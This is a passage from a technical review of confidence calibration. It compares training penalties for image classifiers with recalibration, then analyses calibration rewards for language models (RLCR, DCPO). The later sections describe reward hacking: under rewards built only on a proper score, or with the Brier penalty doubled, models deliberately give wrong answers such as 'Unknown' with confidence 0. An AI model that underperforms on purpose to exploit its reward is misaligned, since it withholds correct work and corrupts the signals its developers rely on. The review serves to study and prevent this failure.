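| ImageNet | Log loss + SB-ECE | 74.7 | 3.11 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet | Log loss + S-AvUC | 75.6 | 2.26 | 2.02 |

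The abstract reports an 82% reduction in ECE on CIFAR-100, from 9.10% with log loss to 1.57% with focal loss and the S-AvUC penalty. This comparison changes the main loss as well as adding a penalty. Focal loss alone lowers the ECE to 4.66%. Adding the penalty lowers it by a further 66%, which accounts for 3.1 of the total 7.5 percentage points.

The abstract also gives a 70% reduction compared with log loss after temperature scaling, which had an ECE of 5.36%. That is a weak baseline, since Guo and colleagues had reached 1.3% on the same dataset, although with a different network and by the usual measure. Temperature scaling also raised the ECE of all three focal-loss networks on CIFAR-100, in the best case from 1.57% to 4.15%. The temperature that minimises log loss doesn't always minimise ECE, but such a large increase is surprising for a nearly calibrated network.

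On the other two datasets, the penalties had less of an advantage over recalibration. On CIFAR-10, the older MMCE penalty with temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, though its lead over SB-ECE without temperature scaling was within the noise. On ImageNet, log loss with temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.17%, slightly better than S-AvUC without it. When both used temperature scaling, S-AvUC's ECE was 0.15 points lower.

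Karandikar and colleagues summarise the benefit with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation here covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same network, which is very small, so *d* shows how repeatable a difference is rather than how much it matters. They count 0.8 as large and 2.0 as huge, and most of their values are much higher. The 0.15-point lead on ImageNet gives a *d* of about 1.1, which counts as large even though hardly any user would notice the difference.

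They tuned each penalty's weight and internal settings, then published the runs with the lowest ECE among those within 1% of the most accurate main-loss run. They don't say in the main text which data they used to choose these runs. If they used the test set, the published ECEs are somewhat too low. Three of the published results fall outside the 1% limit. Compared with log loss alone, log loss with MMCE is 1.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, focal loss with S-AvUC is 1.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and log loss with SB-ECE is 1.1 points less accurate on ImageNet. With squared error as the main loss, S-AvUC lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.0% to 92.0%.

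The main tables include neither log loss nor the Brier score. Mean replacement would also give a low ECE at unchanged accuracy, so these tables can't show whether the probabilities became more useful. Bohdal and colleagues retested SB-ECE and S-AvUC and found that their own method generally did better, but they also judged the methods by test ECE.

### Which gains survive recalibration?

In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) report proper losses and apply the same recalibration to every method. They compare ordinary log loss with six existing training methods: three calibration penalties added to log loss (MMCE, MDCA and S-AvUC) and three modified losses (focal loss and two kinds of label smoothing). The comparison covers eleven pairings of dataset and network, five of them with images. For every method, they choose the settings that give the lowest log loss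 on validation data and usually average the results over four runs.

The table gives the ordinary ECE, in percent, before and after temperature scaling, calculated with 15 equal-width bins. The model trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, is a ResNet-50.

| Dataset and network | Log loss | + MMCE | + MDCA | + S-AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 2.56 → 0.67 | 2.55 → 0.66 |
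| CIFAR-10, wide network | 2.75 → 0.70 | 1.13 → 0.82 | 2.66 → 0.73 | 3.00 → 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 → 1.61 | 6.02 → 1.81 | 6.08 → 1.68 | 5.83 → 1.88 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 8.19 → 1.86 | 7.45 → 1.92 | 7.91 → 1.94 | 7.03 → 1.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.75 → 1.98 | 4.56 → 1.80 | 6.00 → 1.59 | 6.27 → 1.39 |

Before recalibration, MMCE cut the ECE by more than half on CIFAR-10. After recalibration, plain log loss had the lowest ECE in three of the five rows and was within 0.01 points of the lowest in a fourth. The penalties still had a noticeably lower ECE only on Tiny-ImageNet.

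The wide network tested on CIFAR-100 in 2026 has the same design as the one Karandikar and colleagues used in 2021. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 8.19% to 1.86% in 2026, but only from 9.10% to 5.36% in 2021. The different ECE formulas explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. If temperature scaling had worked as well in 2021 as it did in 2026, little of the 70% reduction reported in 2021 would have remained.

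Horowitz and Gal tried four other, more elaborate recalibration methods, some of which use the network's internal features. For each training method, they used the test results to pick the best of the five recalibration methods, which makes every training method look slightly better than it is. With this selection, the three penalties beat plain log loss on ECE in only six of the fifteen image comparisons, and three of those six were on Tiny-ImageNet.

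Proper losses give a similar picture. Recalibration removes much of the calibration error, so the log loss that remains mostly reflects refinement. These are the test log losses after temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Log loss | + MMCE | + MDCA | + S-AvUC | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.181 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.157 |
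| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 0.807 | 0.831 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.768 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.442 | 1.461 | 1.410 | 1.407 | 1.495 |

MMCE did worse than plain log loss in every row. MDCA and S-AvUC did better than log loss in five of their ten comparisons, but three of those leads were about 0.001 or less, while repeated runs typically differed by about 0.01. The other two leads were about 0.03, both on Tiny-ImageNet, where repeated runs differed by nearly as much.

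MMCE did better on text than on images. On the 20 Newsgroups dataset, it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.1% and lowered the log loss after temperature scaling from 0.731 to 0.697, although label smoothing did better still. MMCE also helped on a two-class set of Amazon reviews, where its advantage again remained after recalibration. The image results therefore don't show that the penalty is useless everywhere.

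The test may have understated how well the penalties can work. Horowitz and Gal did not combine MDCA with focal loss, although Hebbalaguppe and colleagues got their best results with that pairing. They tried only weights up to 3 for S-AvUC, and choosing weights by log loss tends to favour weak penalties if strong ones damage the predictions. They also kept the epoch with the lowest validation log loss, which probably left less overconfidence for a penalty to correct.

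### A training method that improves refinement

After an initial period of ordinary training, Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal, finds the ten training images whose internal features are most similar to those of each image. From then on, it adds a penalty when the network gives an image and its neighbours different probabilities. This penalty does not measure calibration error. It is lowest when the probabilities match, whether or not they are right, so a constant predictor would minimise it. Horowitz and Gal therefore keep log loss, a strictly proper loss, as the main objective.

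Suppose the network is right about each of two neighbouring images with probability 0.8, but its confidences are 0.95 and 0.85. Smoothing both to their average, 0.90, lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.025 to 0.020. Both confidences are still 0.10 too high, and a temperature can correct this shared overconfidence. If the true probabilities were instead 0.9 and 0.8, the same averaging would raise the sum from 0.005 to 0.010, because it would remove a real difference. Horowitz and Gal prove that, in general, averaging helps if the squared difference between the two true probabilities is smaller than the expected squared difference between the two errors.

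After temperature scaling, NeSCal had a lower log loss than ordinary training in all eleven pairings. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, it lowered the log loss by 0.076 before temperature scaling and by 0.055 after it, so temperature scaling could not account for about 70% of the gain. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.2%. In three control experiments, linking each image to random images instead of similar ones gave a higher log loss, which supports the explanation based on neighbours.

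Horowitz and Gal were testing their own method, NeSCal, and searched more settings for it than for its rivals. On CIFAR-100 they tried up to 35 combinations of starting epoch and strength for NeSCal, but at most six weights for MMCE. The uneven search weakens the evidence that NeSCal is better than its rivals. It matters less for the comparison between the older penalties and plain log loss, because Horowitz and Gal had no stake in that result.

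### Detection and segmentation

In segmentation a network labels every pixel, so a single image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 262,144 predictions. The bins therefore hold many more predictions than in classification, which reduces the small-batch bias. The reduction is smaller than it would be with that many independent predictions, because predictions for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

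Because most pixels are easy, an average over all of them can also hide large calibration errors in small structures. Suppose 98% of the pixels in a scan are background, with a confidence gap of 0.2 points, and the other 2% belong to a tumour, with a gap of 30 points. If the two groups fall into different bins, the ECE is only 0.8%, and a penalty computed over all pixels would do little to correct the network's confidence about the tumour. The small structures that doctors care about therefore need a separate check. The gain that Hebbalaguppe and colleagues reported for photographs is an average over all pixels, so it doesn't show where the improvement occurred.

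For object detectors, the result depends on which boxes are evaluated and how a correct box is defined. A detector normally discards boxes with low scores, so a penalty that changes the scores also changes which boxes are evaluated. Popordanoska and colleagues' results show that changing the definition of a correct box can turn an improvement into a deterioration. Comparisons between detectors are therefore meaningful only if both choices are fixed in advance.

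### Results on shifted data

Karandikar and colleagues also tested whether calibrating during training works better than fitting a temperature on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with corruptions such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Networks trained for calibration had a lower ECE on these images than networks trained on log loss, with or without a fitted temperature. Focal loss and MMCE did best, although both had generally done worse than the new penalties on ordinary test images.

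S-AvUC had the lowest ECE on altered versions of ImageNet, but on the hardest version, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ECE was roughly 22% to 24% with every loss. The shift affected ECE far more than the choice of loss did. Karandikar and colleagues concluded that they couldn't recommend any one method for shifted data.

Horowitz and Gal repeated the test with corrupted images, apparently without recalibration. The ECEs, in percent, are averages over all corruptions and strengths:

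| Dataset and network | Log loss | + MMCE | + MDCA | + S-AvUC | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 15.89 | 8.80 | 16.25 | 16.45 | 8.89 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 17.43 | 9.48 | 17.68 | 18.11 | 10.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.36 | 21.44 | 21.53 | 21.18 | 12.83 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 25.46 | 24.04 | 25.77 | 23.79 | 16.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.21 | 20.41 | 22.13 | 22.83 | 13.88 |

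Focal loss helped on every dataset, and MMCE helped substantially on CIFAR-10. MDCA and S-AvUC made little difference on any dataset. These results agree with the 2021 results on focal loss, but they don't support the broader claim that training for calibration helps under shift.

The successful methods work by lowering confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-50 trained on log loss was right 71.7% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 88%. With MMCE, accuracy was 70.9% and confidence about 80%. The log loss on these images also fell from 1.24 to 0.98, so the probabilities improved overall. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 also lowers confidence, and Horowitz and Gal's figures don't show how much of the gain it would have provided. The 2021 comparison suggests that temperature scaling would not have provided the full gain,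 but that evidence is limited to ECE and comes from an experiment in which temperature scaling worked poorly.

Lowering a network's confidence is harmful if the network wasn't overconfident. On two tabular datasets, log loss gave ECEs of 1.1% and 1.5%, while focal loss gave ECEs above 14%. Temperature scaling undid much, but not all, of this increase.

### Separating real gains from apparent ones

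Two cases from Horowitz and Gal's tables show how misleading ECE can be on its own. In one, a penalty improved ECE but made most other measures worse, and in the other, a penalty made ECE slightly worse but improved most other measures.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: log loss | with MMCE | Tiny-ImageNet: log loss | with S-AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (%) | 2.46 | 0.83 | 5.75 | 6.27 |
| Accuracy (%) | 93.7 | 93.2 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
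| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.478 | 0.469 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.186 | 0.203 | 1.442 | 1.407 |
| Top-label refinement term | 0.0424 | 0.0439 | 0.1463 | 0.1434 |
| Average error rate when abstaining (%) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| Local calibration error (%) | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ECE on corrupted images (%) | 15.9 | 8.8 | 22.2 | 22.8 |

Lower is better in every row except accuracy. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the overall pattern matters more than any single difference.

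A proper loss is the most useful addition to ECE. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranks them by how much they improve the Brier score. Recalibration can't improve refinement, so a better Brier score must come from better calibration. Always predicting the base rate gets no credit under this ranking.

The ranking of recalibration methods depended on the measure. Methods that sort predictions into bins and give each bin a single probability did well on ECE but generally poorly on the Brier score, and on several benchmarks they were worse than no recalibration. Smooth methods did better. On the multi-class image tasks, the uncorrected networks beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods on average, while the best method, a heavily regularised relative of temperature scaling called structured matrix scaling, beat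 about 95%. Structured matrix scaling is therefore a stronger baseline than temperature scaling for judging a training penalty, but it was not among Horowitz and Gal's five recalibration methods.

A proper loss alone isn't enough to judge a training penalty, because retraining can change refinement as well as calibration. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, adding MMCE lowered the log loss by 9%, from 0.197 to 0.179, but after temperature scaling was applied to both networks, the one trained with MMCE was 13% worse. For someone who plans to recalibrate anyway, the relevant comparison is the one after recalibration.

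Reporting refinement separately shows where a gain comes from. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, NeSCal lowered the top-label refinement term from 0.124 to 0.116, while the three calibration penalties left it between 0.124 and 0.125. The refinement estimate uses bins and covers only the predicted class, so it can disagree with the log loss, which covers all classes.

Another test is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows a second measure, which is the error rate when a network answers only the cases it is most confident about, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. This measure depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks the answers, so MMCE's poor result may come mainly from its lower accuracy.

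Focal loss shows why ranking needs its own test. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 trained with focal loss had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score than with ordinary training, and less than half the ECE. But its average error rate when abstaining was 0.86%, compared with 0.66% for the network trained on log loss. A hospital that sends the least certain images to a doctor would have been better off with the network trained on log loss. Recalibrating with a temperature hardly changes this, because it leaves the order of the confidences nearly the same.

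Karandikar and colleagues warn that better calibration overall doesn't mean better calibration for every group, and suggest applying their penalties to each protected group separately. Each batch would then need enough cases from each group to estimate its calibration error reliably.

Local calibration error compares probabilities with outcomes among images that have similar internal features, so it doesn't require groups defined in advance. On Tiny-ImageNet, the four methods with the lowest ECE all had a higher local error than plain log loss. S-AvUC had the highest ECE and the lowest local error. The comparison is imperfect because similarity is based on each network's own features and the measure averages over all 200 classes. Still, it shows that local error can rise while ECE falls.

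Shifted data can change which network does better, as the last row of the table shows. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the network with MMCE had better ECE and log loss, though it was worse on most measures for ordinary images. The choice of network therefore depends on the images it will be used on and whether labelled examples of them will be available for recalibration.

It also helps to evaluate a model with a different calibration measure from the one in its training loss. MMCE's gain on CIFAR-10 holds under two such measures. ECE computed with equal numbers of examples in each bin fell from 2.45% to 0.77%, and a class-by-class version fell from 0.58% to 0.40%. Karandikar and colleagues also checked their results with several alternative measures, including one without bins. But a second calibration measure only guards against training that exploits the details of the first.

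## What happens when calibration becomes a reward for a language model?

A calibration penalty can change a classifier's probabilities but not the correct label of an image. A language model, however, chooses both its answer and its confidence, so it can pick an answer whose correctness is easy to predict. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, its confidence is exactly right, and even a strictly proper loss gives the output a perfect score. Training therefore favours this answer over a better one.

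In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a program compares them with the correct answer. Training then makes the outputs that earned more reward more likely.

To train the model's confidence too, developers add a calibration term to the reward and ask the model to write its confidence after its answer, as a number between 0 and 1. The training algorithm needs only the reward's value, not its derivative, so the jumps in accuracy that complicated DCA and binned ECE are no longer an obstacle. But the calibration term can now change which questions the model answers correctly, raising or lowering its accuracy.

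### How large can the calibration term be?

Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. A simple combined reward is

$$\text{reward} = a - k\,(c-a)^2,$$

which is 1 for a correct answer minus $k$ times the Brier score. If an honest attempt is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p) - k\,(c-p)^2.$$

Because the Brier score is proper, honest confidence ($c = p$) is optimal for every $k$, and it earns $p - kp(1-p)$. A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Comparing the two shows that trying pays only if

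$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, any chance of being right makes the attempt worthwhile. With $k = 2$, the chance must be above 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with honest confidence:

| Chance of being right | k = 1 | k = 2 | Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
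| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

A model that would be right 30% of the time earns 0.09 on average by trying if $k = 1$, but loses 0.12 if $k = 2$, so it would then score better by giving up. Without any reward for correctness, even a model that is right 99% of the time would score better by failing on purpose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that two earlier methods for language models allowed this because they rewarded only the confidence.

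### RLCR: correctness minus a Brier score

Damani and colleagues use $k = 1$ and call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. When confidence is set this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

The theorem doesn't cover a model whose stated confidence $c$ still differs from its chance $p$ of being right, as it usually does when training starts. With $k = 1$, the expected reward simplifies to $c(2p - c)$, which is negative if $c$ is more than twice $p$. A model that is right 30% of the time but states 0.9 gets an expected reward of −0.27. Giving up would raise that to 0, and lowering the confidence to 0.3 would raise it to 0.09, but training could find giving up first.

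Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Damani and colleagues' main experiment, started in about this position. Before training, its accuracy on the test questions was 39.7% and its Brier score was 0.53, which gave an average reward of −0.13, but it still learned to answer.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. For training, the researchers made 20,000 examples with eight paragraphs each. A third contained both necessary paragraphs, a third only one, and a third neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. The HotpotQA test questions came with both necessary paragraphs, and the researchers used six other datasets to test how well the results carried over to new kinds of question. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong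 one.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Ranking | Accuracy, new datasets (%) | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

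With the correctness-only reward, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, 0.37, and the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance. A model gets these values when it claims to be nearly certain of every answer.

Much of RLCR's improvement could come from giving every answer the same confidence. A constant confidence of 0.62, the model's accuracy, would have a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better, although its ranking score of 0.69 shows that its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

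The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its average output from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's ECE was still 0.21 on the new datasets. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one of these answers can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but tended to be higher on the new datasets.

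A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10, and its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the correctness-only reward. A separate classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10 and scored higher on ranking (0.78 compared with 0.67), but it required training and running a second model of the same size. Supervised training on 500 examples with written uncertainty analyses raised RLCR's ranking score to 0.78 too, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the extra training made the model forget earlier skills.

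### Which rewards give no reason to fail?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, generalise the theorem to any pair of smooth functions, $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A model can always lower its chance of being right by writing nonsense some of the time. They call a reward non-hackable if honest confidence is optimal and the model never gains by lowering its chance of being right. They prove that this requires two conditions:

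1. For every confidence $c$ between 0 and 1,
$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0.$$
2. As the confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

The first condition comes from the expected reward, $p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$. If honest confidence is optimal, its derivative with respect to $c$ must be zero at $c = p$, which gives the equality. The inequality means that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.

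For the second condition, suppose the model's chance of being right rises slightly and its honest confidence rises with it. The confidence was already optimal, so adjusting it has no first-order effect. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

$$f(p) - g(p),$$

the extra reward for being right. This difference never shrinks as the confidence rises, so if it is not negative at zero confidence, it is not negative anywhere.

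If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus $k$ times the Brier score, then the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at zero confidence is $1 - k$, so the reward is safe up to $k = 1$. With log loss, this difference goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness makes the scheme safe at every confidence. In their abstract, Damani and colleagues extend their guarantee to any bounded proper score. This claim is slightly too broad, because the reward for a right answer must also be large enough. For example, twice the Brier score is bounded but fails with a correctness reward of 1.

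Tan and colleagues classify $k = 2$ as non-hackable for probabilities above 0.25, where the expected reward starts to rise with the chance of being right. At $p = 0.3$, however, failing completely raises the expected reward more than a small improvement does, so the threshold for a model that can fail completely is 0.5.

The conditions also have an interpretation in terms of a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Now imagine many quizzes with different thresholds, where a stated confidence of $c$ means answering every quiz with a threshold below $c$. If $w(t)$ is the weight on each threshold, the total rewards are

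$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$. The weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ give exactly the RLCR reward. Equal weights give $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid.

The weights determine which errors in stated confidence lower the expected reward more. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.7. Under RLCR, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Both rewards are proper, so the difference matters only when a model's estimate of its chances is inexact.

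### Deliberate errors in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with 13 different rewards on each of four datasets: HotpotQA, a version of it with two randomly chosen paragraphs removed ("Modified" in the table), and the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They repeated some runs with Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct and report broadly similar results. The table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy, in percent, for seven of the rewards.

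| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness − log loss | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
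| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

When the reward contained only a proper score, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. By the end of training with unsafe rewards, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

With $k = 2$, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell proportionally more on harder questions. It dropped from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard questions, a relative loss of 54%, compared with 45% on the medium questions and 16% on the easy ones. In percentage points, the medium questions lost most, 19 compared with 11 for the hard ones, because the model had originally answered more of them correctly. The grading program counts "Unknown" as wrong, though some users might prefer that answer when a paragraph is missing. The model also answered "Unknown" to questions it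 could have answered correctly.

The theory doesn't fully predict when this happens. With $k = 2$, the model gave up on every DeepMath question, including easy ones it would otherwise have answered correctly 53% of the time. On BigMath, it kept trying even the hard questions, where its accuracy was well below 50%.

One possible explanation is that the model couldn't yet tell hard questions from easy ones. If it gives every question in a dataset the same confidence, it gets more reward by giving up on all of them when its average accuracy is below 50%, as it probably was on DeepMath. Average accuracy was higher on HotpotQA, so trying every question brought more reward. In the modified version, the missing paragraphs help the model recognise the harder questions, which would explain the selective losses. The log-loss results also fit this explanation. With log loss, trying brings more reward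 only when accuracy is above about 65%, and accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model kept answering, was just over that.

Log loss can be made safe by giving it a small enough weight and excluding confidences very close to 0. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors with a weight of $1/\ln 202$ (about 0.19) and a minimum confidence of 1/202.

The sound rewards mostly caused little loss of accuracy. RLCR's accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the correctness-only reward's on every dataset and difficulty level. The hybrid was an exception on DeepMath, where accuracy on easy questions fell from 53% to 33%. A reward can therefore produce a less accurate model even if it gives no incentive to answer incorrectly.

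Among the sound rewards, those that penalise overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, roughly as the theory predicts. Qwen 3 was an exception on DeepMath, where many of its outputs had an invalid format.

### DCPO: separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from the university's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes RLCR as penalising the gap between confidence and accuracy. That is only part of what a Brier score measures. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, propose a reward that fits the description better. Their method, DCPO, works as follows:

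1. The model writes eight responses to each question, each with its reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. The reasoning and the answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence earns a separate reward,
$$-\,\bigl|\,c - \bigl(\lambda\,\bar{a} + (1-\lambda)\,a\bigr)\bigr|,$$
where $\bar{a}$ is the share of the eight responses that are right, $a$ shows whether this response is right, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture.
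4. Each reward acts only on its own part of the text. The calibration signal never reaches the tokens of the reasoning or the answer.

The last step removes the direct incentive for deliberate errors, because a wrong answer can no longer earn extra reward for being easy to predict. RLCR removes that incentive through the size of its calibration term. Some indirect influence remains in DCPO because the same weights produce both parts of the text.

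Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five tests. All the ECE values in the table refer to confidences that the model stated in words:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| – with only the group average as target | 60.5 | 0.209 |
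| – with only the response's own result as target | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| – without separating the rewards | 57.3 | 0.258 |

DCPO lowered the ECE from the untrained model's 0.435 to 0.128. Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if an overconfident model's confidence stays the same. But the correctness-only model also became more accurate, and its ECE was still 0.372. RLCR came close to DCPO on ECE, so DCPO's clearer advantage over RLCR was in accuracy. DCPO also ranked answers better on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its ranking score on the 2025 edition was 0.95, compared with 0.62 for RLCR.

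### Is DCPO's confidence reward proper?

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not proper, so it doesn't necessarily lead to calibrated confidence. The absolute value causes the problem, as it did in small bins, because it makes the best report the median of the target instead of the mean.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3, and the target is the group average alone. With a single response, the target is 0 or 1, and 0 is more likely, so the best report is 0. With eight responses, the median number of right answers is two, so the best report is 0.25. A larger group therefore reduces the distortion but does not remove it. With eight responses, the best report is still 0 for any probability below about 0.08 and 1 for those above about 0.92.

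Mixing in the response's own result makes the distortion larger again. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best report in this example is about 0.19 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Ma and colleagues prove that the confidence converges to the model's accuracy, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, which their reward is not. The low ECE of the variant that used only the response's own result does not answer this objection. In theory, that reward favours confidences of exactly 0 or 1, and the ECE of a model that states only those values is the share of answers it misjudges. An ECE of 0.138 would fit a model that rounds every confidence to 0 or 1 and misjudges about 14% of its answers.

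The separation of rewards doesn't depend on the absolute value. With a squared difference, the best report is the mean of the target, so a pure group-average target would give 0.3 for any group size. But all eight responses share the group average, so it teaches the model how hard the question is, not whether a particular answer is right. A Brier score on the response's own result, applied only to the confidence tokens, would be strictly proper for that answer.

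### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues separate the two rewards because they claim that accuracy and calibration fundamentally conflict. According to their proof, if a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, the change that raises accuracy fastest makes calibration worse.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its average confidence is 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Lowering its average confidence makes its higher-confidence outputs less likely, and these are more often right. The proof measures this conflict using the covariance between confidence and correctness. The measure is −0.025 in this example, and a negative value means that lowering confidence conflicts with improving accuracy.

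However, the proof treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, though accuracy depends on the same weights. Making right answers more likely also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If calibration is the absolute gap between average confidence and average accuracy, including this effect adds the variance of correctness, which is 0.25 here, and the total becomes +0.225. The claimed conflict then disappears for any overconfident model. Its total can never be negative, because the covariance of correctness with a number between 0 and 1 is at most the variance of correctness.

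The evidence on whether rewarding calibration lowers accuracy is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 60.4% without stating a confidence and 57.4% when it had to state one. RLCR had 56.5%, which is 3.9 points below the first figure and 0.9 below the second. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR did better on three of the five mathematics tests and worse on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each. On two sets of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% and from 27.8% to 24.8% with RLCR, while DCPO scored 31.4% and 28.3%. Tan and colleagues found smaller losses with RLCR's reward, at most about two points.

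A weaker kind of conflict could explain both sets of results. Under RLCR, a right answer given with confidence $c$ scores $2c$ more than a wrong one with the same confidence, whereas under the correctness-only reward it always scores 1 more. The RLCR gap is only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1 and rises to 1.8 at 0.9. The best policy is still to answer each question as well as possible, but the incentive to learn is weaker on questions where the model's confidence is low. RLCR's losses on AIME and its gains on easier mathematics tests fit this pattern.

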